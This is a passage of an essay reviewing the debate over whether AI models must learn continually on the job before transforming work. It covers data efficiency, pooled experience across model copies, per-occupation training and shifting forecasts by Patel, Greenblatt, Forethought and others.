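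Patel's most striking evidence that models learn inefficiently is how much more language they are trained on than people take in. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, "close to a million fold difference". (At ten trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold.) An essay on the forum LessWrong replies that this compares a learner prepared by evolution and years of sight and touch with a network that starts from nothing. It estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading collection of training text contains. Patel answers that the human genome is far too small to hold a trained model, and that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of this input. The AI safety researcher Steven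 Byrnes, whose views the LessWrong essay also discusses, adds that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The gap is probably real, but the million-fold figure mostly compares a model's whole training with a person's whole upbringing. On the job, a trained model can also draw on what it has already learned, and it can act on a correction after receiving it once, but it is much less efficient at turning that correction into a lasting change in its weights.

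### Long projects without lasting learning

Greenblatt also argued in 2025 that something other than an inability to learn usually held AI back. When working independently on software, models could not match a person given three hours, mostly because they got confused or carried out a series of steps poorly.

They soon got much better at this. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes agents that did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects, after an hour or two of written guidance. The agents could write tests and keep changing the program until it passed them, so their mistakes seldom ruined the work. Evidently an AI system can do some very long tasks without first learning the job as an employee would. But the code was poor, and a software engineer also has to decide what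 to build and judge whether it was worth building.

Poor judgement was the biggest remaining obstacle in Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety research. On the software projects, agents stopped before attempting serious improvements and made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. Greenblatt thought 15 minutes of advice every day or so would help a lot, but found that the agents weren't very good at using it. Developers have released much stronger models since.

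It is unclear whether better judgement has to come from learning on the job. Greenblatt thinks it comes mostly from the first stage of training on text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. Kahneman and Klein found that human experts acquire it through long practice with quick, clear feedback, and a developer may be able to give an AI such practice before release. A fire commander's sense of when a floor will collapse is useful in any city, but an editor's sense of what one podcast's audience enjoys has to come largely from that audience.

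### Training a model for each occupation

Another reply to Patel is that companies can specialise a model in stages. A developer might train it for legal work, then for one country's law, and a large firm could train it further on its own cases. The model would then need context and notes only for what the training hadn't covered. Greenblatt thinks that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

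Patel's counterexample in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher at a dinner with Patel said it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would build a separate training process for every small task in one laboratory. A human assistant learns such tasks from a few remarks.

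Evidence from Danish managers suggests that both are partly right. The managers estimate that ten years of relevant experience elsewhere cuts the time a person needs to learn a job by about two-thirds. Training for an occupation might shorten a model's learning by as much, but the model would still have to learn the practices of each workplace, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

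Training in advance also requires situations that can be repeated. Patel points out that current methods need thousands of attempts at the same situation, even when a program can check the result. A developer can have agents repair a thousand copies of a piece of software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case. Simulations may help with the checkout, but they are much less likely to reproduce a particular jury.

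Patel also argues that AI companies contradict themselves by spending billions to teach models to use spreadsheets and browsers. If models will soon learn on the job, he reasons, this spending is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But the ability to learn on the job doesn't make earlier training pointless, since people go to school and then learn on the job too. Teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, as Patel concedes for browsers.

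### A thousand copies for one week

In June 2025 Patel expected "a huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once they could learn continually, because one model could combine what all its copies had learned in different jobs. Suppose 1,000 copies each process insurance claims for one week. Together they gain

1,000 / 52 = 19 worker-years

of experience, about half a career. How much this helps any one copy depends on where they all work.

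| Where the 1,000 copies work | Pooled experience of claims work | Experience of each copy's own workplace |
|---|---|---|
| All at one insurer | 19 worker-years | 19 worker-years |
| 50 at each of 20 insurers | 19 worker-years | 50 weeks |
| One at each of 1,000 insurers | 19 worker-years | 1 week |

Only the general part of what they learn is useful at other insurers. If the job is slow to learn, the Danish managers' answers suggest that 60% of the learning is general, which would leave the equivalent of about 11 worker-years. If the job is quick to learn, their answers suggest 10%, which would leave about 2 worker-years, though 10% may well be too low.

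Nineteen worker-years in one week is also different from 19 years in the job. Every copy has had a first week, and none has seen a forecast fail at the end of the year or a client return after a badly handled claim. The copies will also have learned many of the same things. If each doubling of experience removes 20% of the remaining mistakes, as on Wright's curve, the share left after pooling the work of 1,000 copies is

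0.8^(log₂ 1,000) = 11%

A second thousand copies would only lower it to 9%. By December 2025, Patel had made a similar point, doubting that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. Patel also expected continual learning to arrive gradually, with rival companies soon copying the first partial success.

Greenblatt adds that the jump will be slower if efficient learning takes a lot of computing. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as the best people and used no more computing than a brain would therefore produce a vastly superhuman system almost at once. Greenblatt thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research before it learns that efficiently.

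Running the resulting models could also be expensive. Patel estimates that a large model uses its hardware efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once from the same weights. A big company with its own version of the weights might have enough work for that, but a single user with their own version might need over 100 times as much computing for each piece of text. A podcast with a few editors could therefore be among the last employers to get a model with its own weights, unless small additional sets of weights are enough.

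### Learning to learn somewhere else

The research organisation Forethought accepts that today's algorithms need far too much data to learn every job. But its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI could first automate AI research inside a data centre and discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects a better algorithm developed on digital tasks to transfer to ordinary jobs, as AlphaZero's did between games. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both by using the same learning algorithm for each.

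The new algorithm would still need examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. To learn skills specific to one role, AI would have to shadow the person doing the job, which would take longer. Companies might also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive agreements could solve this, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the burst of research progress.

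The argument that learning algorithms transfer is persuasive, since people learn claims processing with brains that evolved for other purposes, but AI might still not learn every job quickly. Psychotherapists have human learning ability, yet their patients' results did not improve over years of practice. An efficient algorithm would have the same trouble without feedback on which decisions were right. Four months of recordings, however many people made them, also leave out consequences that take a year to appear.

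If Forethought is right, AI does not need to learn on the job before it transforms most jobs. It only has to become good enough at AI research, where a company can measure many results quickly and controls the whole workplace.

### What has changed since June 2025

Patel's position has changed the most. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, and that December called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build human-level AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects such researchers to produce superintelligence by 2030. The main reasons are how quickly AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and how much it already speeds up research at AI companies. METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast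 on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still complains about AI's learning, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, Patel's view of what has to come first has changed. Cindy Wu objects to the new view, arguing that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel suggests measures such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would test learning directly, though a game gives much clearer feedback than a video's audience does.

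Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had argued for this route in a comment on Patel's original essay. He gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the discovery. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, on the other side of that debate, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

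In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Lambert's view has changed less. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.
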